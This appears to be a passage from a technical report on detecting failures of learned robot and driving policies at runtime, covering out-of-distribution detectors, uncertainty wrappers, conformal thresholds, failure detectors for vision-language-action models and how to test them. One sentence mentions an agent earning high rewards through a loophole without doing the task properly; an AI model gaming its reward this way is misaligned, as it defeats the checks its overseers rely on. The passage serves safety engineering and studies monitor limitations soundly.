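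An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share because they learned from the same images, as with the grey coat at the depot. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network, runs it several times on the same image with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. Evidential methods need only one run, because the network learns to output an uncertainty estimate along with its answer. Both methods still depend on a single set of training data and share its gaps.

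Disagreement among networks that control a robot can also be a weak sign of failure. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, measured disagreement among three control networks for a surgical robot. This measure detected 32.2 per cent of failed runs, including 19 of the 20 in which the robot dropped a needle, but none of the 20 in which the needle slipped in the gripper. The networks can agree on the right movement even when something goes wrong as the robot carries it out.

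### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection compares the current input with the training data. One common method uses the network's internal features, a list of numbers that it computes from each image, and calculates their Mahalanobis distance from the training average:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the current image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together. Suppose one feature has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a second, independent feature has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. An image with values of 130 and 50 has a d² of 9, and one with values of 130 and 65 has a d² of 18. The output is a distance, not a probability of error, so engineers still have to choose a threshold.

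Random network distillation scores how unfamiliar an input is without using a distance formula. Engineers freeze a network with random weights and train a second network to imitate its output on familiar data. The imitation is worse on unfamiliar inputs, so the size of the mismatch serves as the score. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose this method over ensembles because it had done better in earlier work and needs much less computation.

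Neither method can reveal a mistake on an image that looks ordinary. For example, the van's detector may miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car on a normal weekday morning. An unfamiliar image can also be harmless, such as one showing bunting across the road for an open day. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to discard those that do not threaten the task. The safety case then also has to cover real failures that this filter discards by mistake.

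### Learning to predict perception errors

Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas developed introspective perception, in which a separate network learns from the perception system's mistakes. In one application, a robot avoided obstacles with a stereo camera, which works out distances by comparing two images. During training, the robot also carried a depth sensor. Where the camera and the depth sensor disagreed, software labelled that part of the image as a missed obstacle or a false one. The network learned to predict these errors from the camera image alone, so the robot no longer needed the depth sensor after training.

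The output shows which parts of the image are unreliable. A planner can then slow the robot near a patch of glare and still use the rest of the scene. Nobody has to list the causes in advance, because the network can learn that blank walls or reflections on a wet floor tend to cause errors.

However, the network learns only from errors that the reference sensor exposes. If the van's camera and a laser scanner both miss the glass doors of the library, the software records a correct result, and the network learns that glass doors are safe. It may also fail to predict errors whose causes were absent from the training runs.

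### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed uncertainty wrappers, which estimate how likely a model is to be wrong without changing the model. A wrapper's inputs are observable conditions such as rain, light or dirt on the lens. A decision tree sorts test images into groups with similar conditions and error rates. For each group, engineers count the model's errors and calculate an upper bound on the error probability at a chosen confidence level.

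Suppose the van's detector makes 10 errors on 1,000 test images from dry daylight and 40 errors on 200 images from heavy rain at dusk. The observed error rates are 1 and 20 per cent, and the upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence are about 1.7 and 25 per cent. In service, the wrapper identifies the current conditions and attaches the matching bound to each output. It also estimates the chance that the van is outside the scope the tests covered. If that chance is 1 per cent in dry daylight, the combined figure is:

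1 − (1 − 0.017) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

This output suits a safety case better than a distance or a standard deviation, because an assessor can check the bound against the error counts. But the wrapper cannot distinguish between cases within a group. A pedestrian in a dark coat and one in a yellow jacket get the same 1.7 per cent in dry daylight, even if the detector misses the dark coat far more often. The bound also assumes that the test images in each group represent what the van will meet, although the company can later revise the error rates with field data.

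### Linking uncertainty to hazards and the ODD

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose deriving a wrapper's conditions from the hazard analysis rather than from whatever data the engineers happen to have. Their example is the object detector in an automated valet parking system. They start with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by other objects, and trace its causes in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine to produce a larger one. From each event they derive measurable conditions, such as fog, illumination, speed or a wet surface, which become attributes of the ODD.

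They then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each item depends on the items that influence it. The network also accounts for how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, the detector's uncertainty as estimated by Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were. While the car operates, its sensors supply data on current conditions, and the network calculates a confidence score for each part of the safety argument. For example, a rain sensor's reading might indicate an 80 per cent chance of heavy rain and a 20 per cent chance of light rain. If the detector is right 90 per cent of the time in heavy rain and 99 per cent in light rain, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 92 per cent.

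The link to hazards shows an assessor why each condition is in the model. But this confidence score does not account for hazards missing from the fault tree, and it will be wrong if a sensor misreads the weather. Experts set the initial probabilities, which engineers can later refine with operating or simulation data.

So far, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have built a proof of concept, and they do not report how many detector failures it would catch. A decision tree learned their example ODD limits from simulations, and some of these limits contradict each other. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places the car inside the ODD and another outside.

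### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Many of these scores have no natural alarm threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from a sample of recorded scores, called calibration scores. (Calibration here means choosing a threshold, not checking whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.) Suppose the campus van completes 99 successful trips, and software records the highest score from each. The company will accept a false alarm on 5 per cent of successful trips. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and works out which one to use:

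k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

In this formula, n is the number of calibration scores, α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest score. If the next successful trip resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent.

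The software uses the highest score from each trip because the van checks itself many times on the way. With ten checks a second, a five-minute trip has 3,000 checks, and a threshold that 5 per cent of individual scores exceed would produce about 150 alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses the highest score in each run, with an allowance of 10 per cent. Other methods change the threshold during the run, because normal scores may be higher at a difficult stage, such as grasping an object. A changing threshold works less well when successful runs differ greatly in length.

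The 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have collected. With 99 trips, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that the true false alarm rate is above 10 per cent. Huang, Cai and colleagues used 19 successful runs per task, the smallest number that allows a 5 per cent limit, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. With so few runs, the chance of a true rate above 10 per cent is about 1 in 7. Limiting the average false alarm rate to one in 1,000 trips would require at least 999 successful trips.

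Rounding also matters when samples are small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for sample size and so treats its false alarm level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a 5 per cent allowance, the uncorrected rule would pick the 19th smallest score instead of the 20th and raise the average false alarm rate from 4.8 to 9.5 per cent.

The calculation depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration trips and the new trip were equally likely to have occurred in any order. The assumption fails if all 99 calibration trips took place in June and the new one is in November. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour can all break it. Xu and colleagues saw this with a two-arm robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. When they changed the starting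 conditions, such as by using a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one, the thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged almost every successful run.

### Why the bound does not cover missed failures

All 99 calibration trips in the example were successful, so they contain no information about scores on failed trips. A random score would satisfy the same guarantee. It would cause false alarms on 5 per cent of successful trips, but would also flag only 5 per cent of failed ones.

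Huang, Cai and colleagues' surgical experiments show how much detection can vary under one calibration rule. They used the same 5 per cent allowance for every score they compared. Their own score detected 95.6 per cent of failures with a camera on the robot's wrist, but 46.2 per cent with a fixed camera. Another score, which measured the uncertainty of the same model's predictions, detected 1.6 per cent with the fixed camera. In all three cases, no more than 2.5 per cent of successful runs triggered false alarms.

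*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that bounding missed failures as well requires data from failed runs. With 99 failed trips, the company could take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the fifth lowest of these. A new failed trip would then have a 5 per cent chance of staying below the threshold and being missed, if it resembled the earlier ones. This threshold might still cause far too many false alarms, and the alarm might come too late to prevent a collision.

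The error allowance is also a choice. *Foresight* (2026) sets it at 2 per cent on two simulated benchmarks, 10 per cent on a real robot and 20 per cent on another benchmark. A safety case that cites conformal prediction should therefore state the allowance, the number of calibration runs and the conditions of those runs. It should support any claim about detected failures with separate evidence.

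### How end-to-end models change monitoring

Conventional driving software works in stages. One component lists the objects around the vehicle, another predicts how they will move, and a planner chooses a path. A monitor can check the results between stages and raise an alarm if, for example, a pedestrian disappears from the list between two images, or a laser scanner detects something where the camera does not. Uncertainty wrappers and introspective perception also rely on these intermediate results, because engineers need to know what the correct output would have been.

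An end-to-end driving model may skip these stages. So may a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into robot movements. Neither has to produce a list of objects, so a monitor may have no label or distance to give an error probability for. The model still computes information about its surroundings, but Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that it spreads each piece of information over many internal numbers and mixes several pieces in each number. An engineer therefore can't tell from one value whether the model has detected a pedestrian.

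A monitor for such a model can still use the model's inputs, internal values or actions. Engineers can also make a driving model output a list of objects alongside its path, but they then have to show that the path depends on that list. Otherwise the list could include a pedestrian who has no effect on the path.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Most recent work on this problem concerns robot arms controlled by neural networks trained on human demonstrations. The detectors differ mainly in which signals they use.

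FAIL-Detect, a detector by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score uses a network that maps familiar observations to approximately random noise with a known distribution, and unfamiliar ones to values far from that distribution. Computing the score takes 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step. An older method that compares 256 sampled actions takes 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for their real robot.

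*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs, to recognise failure in tasks that were not in the network's training data. The network adds less than a millisecond per step.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if either of two signals exceeds its threshold. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the VLA's internal features from the training data. The second is the difference between successive plans where they overlap. Plans overlap because a VLA typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and plans again. Large differences in the overlap suggest that the robot keeps changing course.

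In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use only the robot's planned movements, measuring how much successive plans differ and how large the movements are. They argue that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so detectors trained on them fit familiar tasks too closely. Developers of closed models may also withhold those features.

Huang, Cai and colleagues instead train a model of how the camera view normally changes after each command. Their detector, FoMo-FD, raises an alarm when the observed change does not fit the model.

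The table reports results on different scales. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures the detector flags and the share of successes it does not flag.

| Detector | Robots and tasks | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Two-arm Franka robot folding towels and wiping spills; four simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy about 74% on the robot and 76% in simulation | On average before a successful run would have finished |
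| *SAFE* | Franka arm on 13 tasks; simulated tasks | ROC-AUC at most 0.64 on new real tasks and 0.78 on new simulated ones | Often early in simulated runs |
| VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues | Two VLAs on six real tasks; simulated tasks | Area under the precision-recall curve 0.63 to 1.00 on real tasks | 8% to 49% of the way through a real run, averaged over thresholds and counting a missed failure as 100% |
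| ActProbe, Huang, Li and colleagues | Four VLAs in simulation; real picking tasks | ROC-AUC 0.71 to 0.76 on new simulated tasks | Based on the first quarter of each run |
| FoMo-FD, Huang, Cai and colleagues | Da Vinci surgical research robot, two real and two simulated tasks | 95.6% of failures detected, 2.5% false alarms (wrist camera) | 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average |

FAIL-Detect's figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the best-performing score in each setting, whereas a company must choose a score in advance. A balanced accuracy of 74 per cent could mean a detection rate of 74 per cent with a false alarm rate of 26 per cent. The campus van in the earlier example could tolerate a rate of only about 1 per cent.

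The results for *SAFE* show that new tasks are much harder for the detector on real robots. The researchers suggest that failures in their 13 tasks were too varied to produce a common pattern in the internal features. In three of five sets of tests on new tasks, the detector also flagged more successful runs than its false alarm bound allowed, because the threshold came from other tasks.

FoMo-FD gives the most useful figures for a safety case because it reports detection and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold. If the same rates applied at the van's crossings, the 100 dangerous failures per million demands in the earlier example would fall to about 30 harmful events, about 25 of them caused by false alarms. Nobody has shown that the rates do apply there. The estimate is also uncertain because the false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent comes from only two false alarms in 80 successful runs,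 and the true rate could be nearly 8 per cent. FoMo-FD detected 98.7 per cent of deliberately caused failures but only 87.8 per cent of natural ones, so tests with staged failures may overstate how well a monitor works in service.

The alarm's average delay of 0.98 seconds would matter more for a vehicle than for a robot arm that has missed its grasp. At 20 km/h, the campus van would travel 5.4 metres in that time before it began to brake. The delay also varied widely. The alarm came after 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens, but after 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position.

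Measuring these delays requires somebody to mark when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) does this and also marks when a robot recovers. Seligmann and colleagues consider the start of a failure arbitrary when a robot may retry a step, so they measure from the start of the run. Their measurements are enough to compare detectors, but they can't show that a van would have had time to stop.

An alarm is also more useful if engineers can tell what caused it. Ahmed and colleagues' detector, MIND, recovers some of the missing intermediate signals by breaking a VLA's internal numbers into features that are mostly inactive. Software gives a feature a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if the description is true almost every time the feature is active. If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active but the one for being near the bowl does not, MIND reports that the robot decided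 to close its gripper too early. On one VLA, using the named features gave half as many false alarms as using all the internal numbers, and a ROC-AUC of 0.991 compared with 0.988.

To check that the names were more than coincidences, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value while the robot operated. For 12 of 14 movement features in another VLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. But the method can only use names from a list that people wrote in advance, so it could not name a cause that nobody had thought to include.

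Confident mistakes are still hard for several of these detectors to catch. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instructions without behaving erratically, because its features look familiar and its plans agree with each other. They also warn that the detector should not be the only safeguard around people. A monitor that looks for erratic plans could similarly miss a failure in a van with an end-to-end driving system that has not detected a pedestrian, because the van might continue straight ahead at a steady speed.

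## Testing whether a competence estimate can be trusted

A van that has failed to detect a pedestrian can report high confidence and drive on without slowing down. The company can find out how often this happens only by comparing the van's confidence estimates with the outcomes of many runs, including failed ones. Dangerous failures are rare, so enough examples are hard to collect. The most commonly published scores can also rank a worse confidence monitor above a better one.

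### Why a confident estimate proves little

Israelsen and colleagues compare overconfidence in machines to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. People often need the same knowledge to do a task well as to notice that they are doing it badly. The campus van has this problem on wet cobbles, because the same wrong grip value makes it drive too fast and makes its simulated stops succeed.

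The two checks in their framework, comparing one indicator with another and using an external standard, both have gaps. The model quality score could cast doubt on a high outcome score, but it is not available until the software has observations to compare with its model. An external standard is weaker if the evaluator expresses it in terms of the agent's rewards, because the agent may earn high rewards through a loophole without doing the task properly. Indicators also miss any problem they were not designed to detect.

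Israelsen and Ahmed cite the Kalman filter as a self-estimate that engineers trust. A Kalman filter combines a model of motion with noisy measurements to estimate, for example, a vehicle's position, and calculates how large its error is likely to be. Engineers trust that figure after comparing it with the true error in simulations and checking that the model fits real sensor data. If the filter gives a standard deviation of one metre, about 68 per cent of its errors should be smaller than a metre. A competence estimate needs to be compared with outcomes in the same way.

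### Defining the failure and the warning time

A test of a competence estimate has four steps:

1. Define the failure that the estimate has to predict, and the latest moment at which a warning is still useful.
2. Collect runs that failed, whether naturally or because engineers injected a fault, along with runs that went well.
3. Fix the alarm threshold on one set of runs, then measure detection, false alarms and timing on another.
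4. Repeat the measurements in conditions that nobody used for tuning.

Changing the definition of failure can change the test result even when the monitor stays the same. Dario and colleagues count their runway detector as wrong if the box it draws overlaps the true box by less than 0.7, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are squares of the same size and the detector's is a fifth of a width too far to one side, the overlap is 0.67, which is an error at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

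The warning time needed depends on the fallback. Suppose the campus van travels at 20 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 2.8 metres before the brakes act and 3.1 metres while braking, so the alarm must come at least 5.9 metres before the crossing. With half the grip, it must come at least 9.0 metres before. The test should count any later alarm as a missed failure.

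Finding the last moment at which a warning is useful is harder when the robot has several possible responses. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms by saving the simulator's state at short intervals and restarting several times from each saved state. After each restart, the robot either carried on or ran a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back. With one control model, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment when the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the manoeuvre was also available, the number rose to 34. But with a weakened version of the same model, on easier tasks, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87. A company therefore has to choose its fallback before it can say how early a warning must be.

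Papers that claim "early" detection often define "early" loosely. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps learning in service and raises an early alarm on 48 per cent of failed runs in one set of simulated tasks. An alarm counts as early if it comes before the shortest time in which the robot had completed the task, so it may still come too late to prevent the failure.

### How many failures a test needs

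If a monitor detects a share c of dangerous failures, and the failures are independent, it will detect all n failures in a test with probability cⁿ. To show a detection rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs enough failures that a monitor with a rate of exactly 90 per cent would rarely get through without a miss:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29

The van fails dangerously on one demand in 10,000, so observing 29 failures would take about 290,000 demands. At 100 occupied crossings a day, one van would have to drive for almost eight years.

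| Detection rate to be shown | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss | Demands needed with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 2,990,000 |

A monitor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would detect all 29 failures in only 23 per cent of such tests. The failures have to be varied as well. If all 29 came from the same cobbles in one wet week, the company would learn little about how well the monitor detects failures caused by glare or hidden pedestrians. To support a separate claim of 90 per cent for each of five kinds of failure, the company would need 145 failures, 29 of each kind.

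False alarms are much easier to measure, because the van makes safe crossings all day. If it made 299 of them without a false alarm, which takes about three days, the company could claim a false alarm rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence. This may be one reason so many papers offer a guarantee on false alarms and none on missed failures.

The company can gather natural failures safely by running the monitor silently, without letting it stop the van, while a safety driver takes over when necessary. Someone who hasn't seen the monitor's output then has to judge from the recordings which takeovers prevented a dangerous failure.

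### Injected failures

Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, for example by adding fog to camera images, delaying a sensor's data or reducing grip in a simulator. They could then collect 29 failures in an afternoon. The main objection is that deliberate failures may be easier to detect than natural ones. The surgical-robot detector FoMo-FD caught a clearly larger share of deliberate failures than of natural ones.

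Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, show that test results depend heavily on the choice of fault. They tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, injected while a learned controller landed a simulated spacecraft. The best detector for each fault separated noisy or missing sensor readings from normal ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.998. The best ROC-AUC was 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 for a fault that changed how the craft responded to particular commands, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

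A detector's performance can also depend on how severe the fault is. When Mittag and colleagues altered the craft's dynamics, one detector's ROC-AUC was 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 on their scale and 0.927 at 0.8. If engineers inject only severe faults, they will measure a high detection rate that is a poor guide to how well the detector catches a sensor slowly getting dirty. They should include the mildest version of each fault that still causes a dangerous failure, and report detection rates for injected and natural failures separately. If the two rates differ, the safety case should rely on the lower one.

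Engineers must also check that the injected fault led to a failure. *OOD-RL-Bench* scores detectors on whether they detect the fault, regardless of how the landing turns out. A monitor for the campus van could score well on such a test by reacting to every blurred image, including those the van handled without difficulty.

Some faults have to be tested in a live run or a simulation. If engineers add fog to a recording, for example, the van still brakes and steers as it did in clear weather. For faults that change the movement, Mittag and colleagues reran the simulation with the fault present, so that the controller's later actions and observations changed too.

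### DARPA's four questions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the most direct attempt to decide what such tests should measure. DARPA (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a reposted summary of the programme's goals, lists contracts worth $20.9 million with SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

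According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked the contractors to specify measures for four qualities.

| Quality | Question | How the campus van could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture every influence on competence? | It has no variable for the road surface |
| Correctness | Does it have the effect of each influence right? | It recognises cobbles but gives them the grip of asphalt |
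| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | It predicts success on 99% of runs and succeeds on 90% |
| Reliability | Does the system keep to the level it has stated? | It starts at the stated 99% and slips to 95% as the brakes wear |

Coverage is the hardest to test, since a test can include only the influences that somebody has thought of. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) later had a simulated drone assess its chances of visiting six targets in 60 seconds, in calm air and in a steady wind (*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*). They found that the assessment captured the change in the drone's ability. But wind was already an input to the drone's model, so the experiment did not test whether the list of influences was complete.

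*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), published by BAE Systems, reports figures for three of the four qualities. Planer and Sierchio assessed a neural network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving vehicle, using 80,000 simulated images with conditions such as rain, snow and darkness. They report coverage above 95 per cent. They measured correctness by how often the assessment predicted the network's "strategy", a group of similar activity patterns inside it. The assessment was right 90 per cent of the time when it had to name one strategy, and 100 per cent when it could give a distribution over several. Fidelity was 80 per cent for a simple summary of the conditions and 99 per cent for a detailed one.

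These figures would be difficult to use in a safety case. Planer and Sierchio do not say how many dangerous errors the assessment flagged or how many false alarms it raised. They give an example of a reliability requirement, that the network must detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time when it is sunny, but they report no reliability results. As printed, the rule for suggesting an alternative seems to apply only when the network is more than 99 per cent likely to fail, which would allow almost any risk. They probably meant a chance of success below 99 per cent. DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, describes the programme as complete and gives no test results.

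### Scoring stated probabilities

Planer and Sierchio based fidelity on the Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues also recommend for outcome assessments. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. Suppose a robot states a 0.9 chance of success before each of ten runs and succeeds in seven. Each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. If the robot had stated 0.7 each time, the score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21.

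No other constant forecast would have done better than 0.7. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when p equals q. The second comes from the randomness of the outcomes. Exaggerating or hedging therefore only worsens the expected score, which is useful when a developer might be tempted to tune the estimate to look good.

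But the robot that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and gives no warning before any of its three failures. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the campus van reports 0.9999 before every crossing, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is about 0.0001, but it detects no failures. If it instead reports 0.6 before every safe crossing and 0.3 before every dangerous one, it is badly calibrated and its Brier score is about 0.16, some 1,600 times worse. Yet an alarm that triggers below 0.5 would then catch every failure without false alarms.

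A monitor needs to separate dangerous runs from safe ones, and calibration does not measure how well it does this. Calibration matters if the safety case uses the probability as a number, for example to compare the risk of two routes. Engineers can check it by grouping runs with similar predicted probabilities of success and comparing each group's actual success rate with the prediction. Checking probabilities close to 1 again takes a lot of data. If the van gives a 0.9999 probability of success for each of 1,000 crossings and all go well, the true failure rate could easily be ten times the predicted one, because a van with that higher rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of 1,000 safe crossings.

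### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of a monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a million demands produced 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. With p for the failure rate, c for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms, which researchers call precision, is:

precision = pc / (pc + f(1 − p))

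For half the van's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000 good demands.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain so many failures. On a test with 100 failed runs and 100 good ones, the same monitor would raise 90 real alarms and one false one, for a precision of 99 per cent. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) includes a simple driving monitor based on time headway, the gap in seconds to the vehicle ahead. It flagged 4 of 9 unsafe cases and 33 of 91 safe ones, so about one alarm in nine was real. If only one case in 10,000 were unsafe, and the monitor flagged the same proportions of safe and unsafe cases, about one alarm in 8,000 would be real. A company should therefore recalculate precision with the failure rate it expects in service before it decides what each alarm will trigger.

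### Scores that favour the wrong monitor

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, notes that studies frequently report ROC-AUC, which covers every threshold, including ones that no vehicle could use. Suppose monitor A gives 60 per cent of failed runs a higher score than any good run, and scores the rest no differently from good runs. Its ROC-AUC is 0.8. Monitor B's scores for failed runs are spread evenly among those of the highest-scoring fifth of good runs, so its ROC-AUC is 0.9. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, A detects 60 per cent of failures and B only 5 per cent.

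Balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold but gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, slightly better than the 0.895 of a monitor with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the van's figures, the residual-risk formula gives 110 harmful events per million demands for the first monitor, which is more than the 100 without any monitor, and about 30 for the second.

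Benchmarks show similar reversals. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best average ROC-AUC (0.874) was also the slowest. It raised the alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score from fault-free runs, and most faulty runs took a long time to exceed it. The second-best detector, at 0.839, took 49 steps.

A monitor can also have a high ROC-AUC without detecting signs of failure. Some studies, including *SAFE*, calculate ROC-AUC from the monitor's highest score in each run. Failed runs are often longer, because the robot keeps trying until its time is up, so even a random score has more chances to reach a high value. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* ended at the time limit, and counting the steps in each run gave a ROC-AUC of 1.000. One monitor measured the time since the arm had last moved noticeably, and its ROC-AUC fell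 from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison used only an early part of each run. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a detector scored 0.812 on runs with no fault, because its output tended to rise with time.

*RESCUE* goes further and calculates whether acting on the alarms is worthwhile. Each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, which costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Five common measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 cost comparisons showed that acting on the alarms was better than ignoring them. One monitor detected 88 per cent of failures, but on average at step 133 of 220, so stopping saved little time. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only with a false alarm rate of at most 1.0 per cent, and its actual rate was 7.3 per cent. Even if a monitor detected failures perfectly, the limit would have been only 2.0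 to 3.3 per cent.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that one type of monitor did reduce the time lost in three of six tests with weaker control models, which failed more often. Detecting a failure would also be worth much more for a van, because a collision does harm, whereas a failure in these simulations only wasted time. But when failures are rarer, a monitor needs a lower false alarm rate to be worth using. The robots failed in about 14 per cent of runs in the example above, and the van fails at one demand in 10,000, so each detected failure would have to be worth about 1,600 times as much for a monitor with the same false alarm rate to break even.

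An easy way to avoid overrating a monitor's score is to compare it with the score of a simpler monitor. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained a monitor on the internal values of an end-to-end driving model. It predicted large planning errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.868, but a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

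*ReAP* (2026) uses an accuracy score that rewards early detection and penalises both misses and false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that keeping missed detections low matters more than a high ROC-AUC in safety-critical uses. It adds that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it, and it calls for a standard for such metrics. Until there is one, a safety case can report the detection rate, false alarm rate and warning time at the threshold the vehicle will actually use.

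### Conditions not used for tuning

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee from conformal prediction does not extend to changed conditions. Engineers therefore have to measure performance under those conditions. In *RESCUE*, a monitor modelled on *SAFE* had a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but raised false alarms on 26.5 per cent of successful runs in new tasks.

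The company should therefore hold back whole conditions for testing, such as every run in heavy rain or in one part of the campus. If it splits its runs at random, the test set will contain near copies of the runs it used for tuning, perhaps from the same junction on the same afternoon. It should also test several changes together. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* kept its false alarm rate between 8 and 9 per cent across its ordinary simulated test suites, but the rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when changes combined and failures became common.

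Real robots provide the most relevant new conditions but usually too few runs. The same researchers had five calibration runs on their real robot and wanted a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. For that rate, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the sixth smallest calibration score, but they had only five scores. They raised the target to 50 per cent and reported no false alarm rate for the real robot. Nine runs would have been enough to set a threshold for 10 per cent, but not to show that it worked.

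## Responding to a low estimate

When the campus van's estimate of its competence drops, the van can slow down, take another route, switch to a simpler controller, stop, ask a remote helper for help or hand over control to a person. Each response relies on certain information and works only in some surroundings. Each also takes time, so an estimate that comes early enough for one response may come too late for another.

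### What each response needs

The table assumes that the van is travelling at 20 km/h and takes half a second to react.

| Response | Time and distance | Information it relies on | Surroundings it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 10 km/h | About 2 seconds and 9 metres with gentle braking | The van's own speed | Traffic behind with room to slow down too |
| Change route | Seconds to plan, and a junction before the difficulty | A current map, road closures, remaining battery charge | Another road that the van can handle |
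| Switch to a simpler controller | A fraction of a second, plus the time for its manoeuvre | Speed, position and obstacles, ideally from separate sensors | Free space to complete the manoeuvre |
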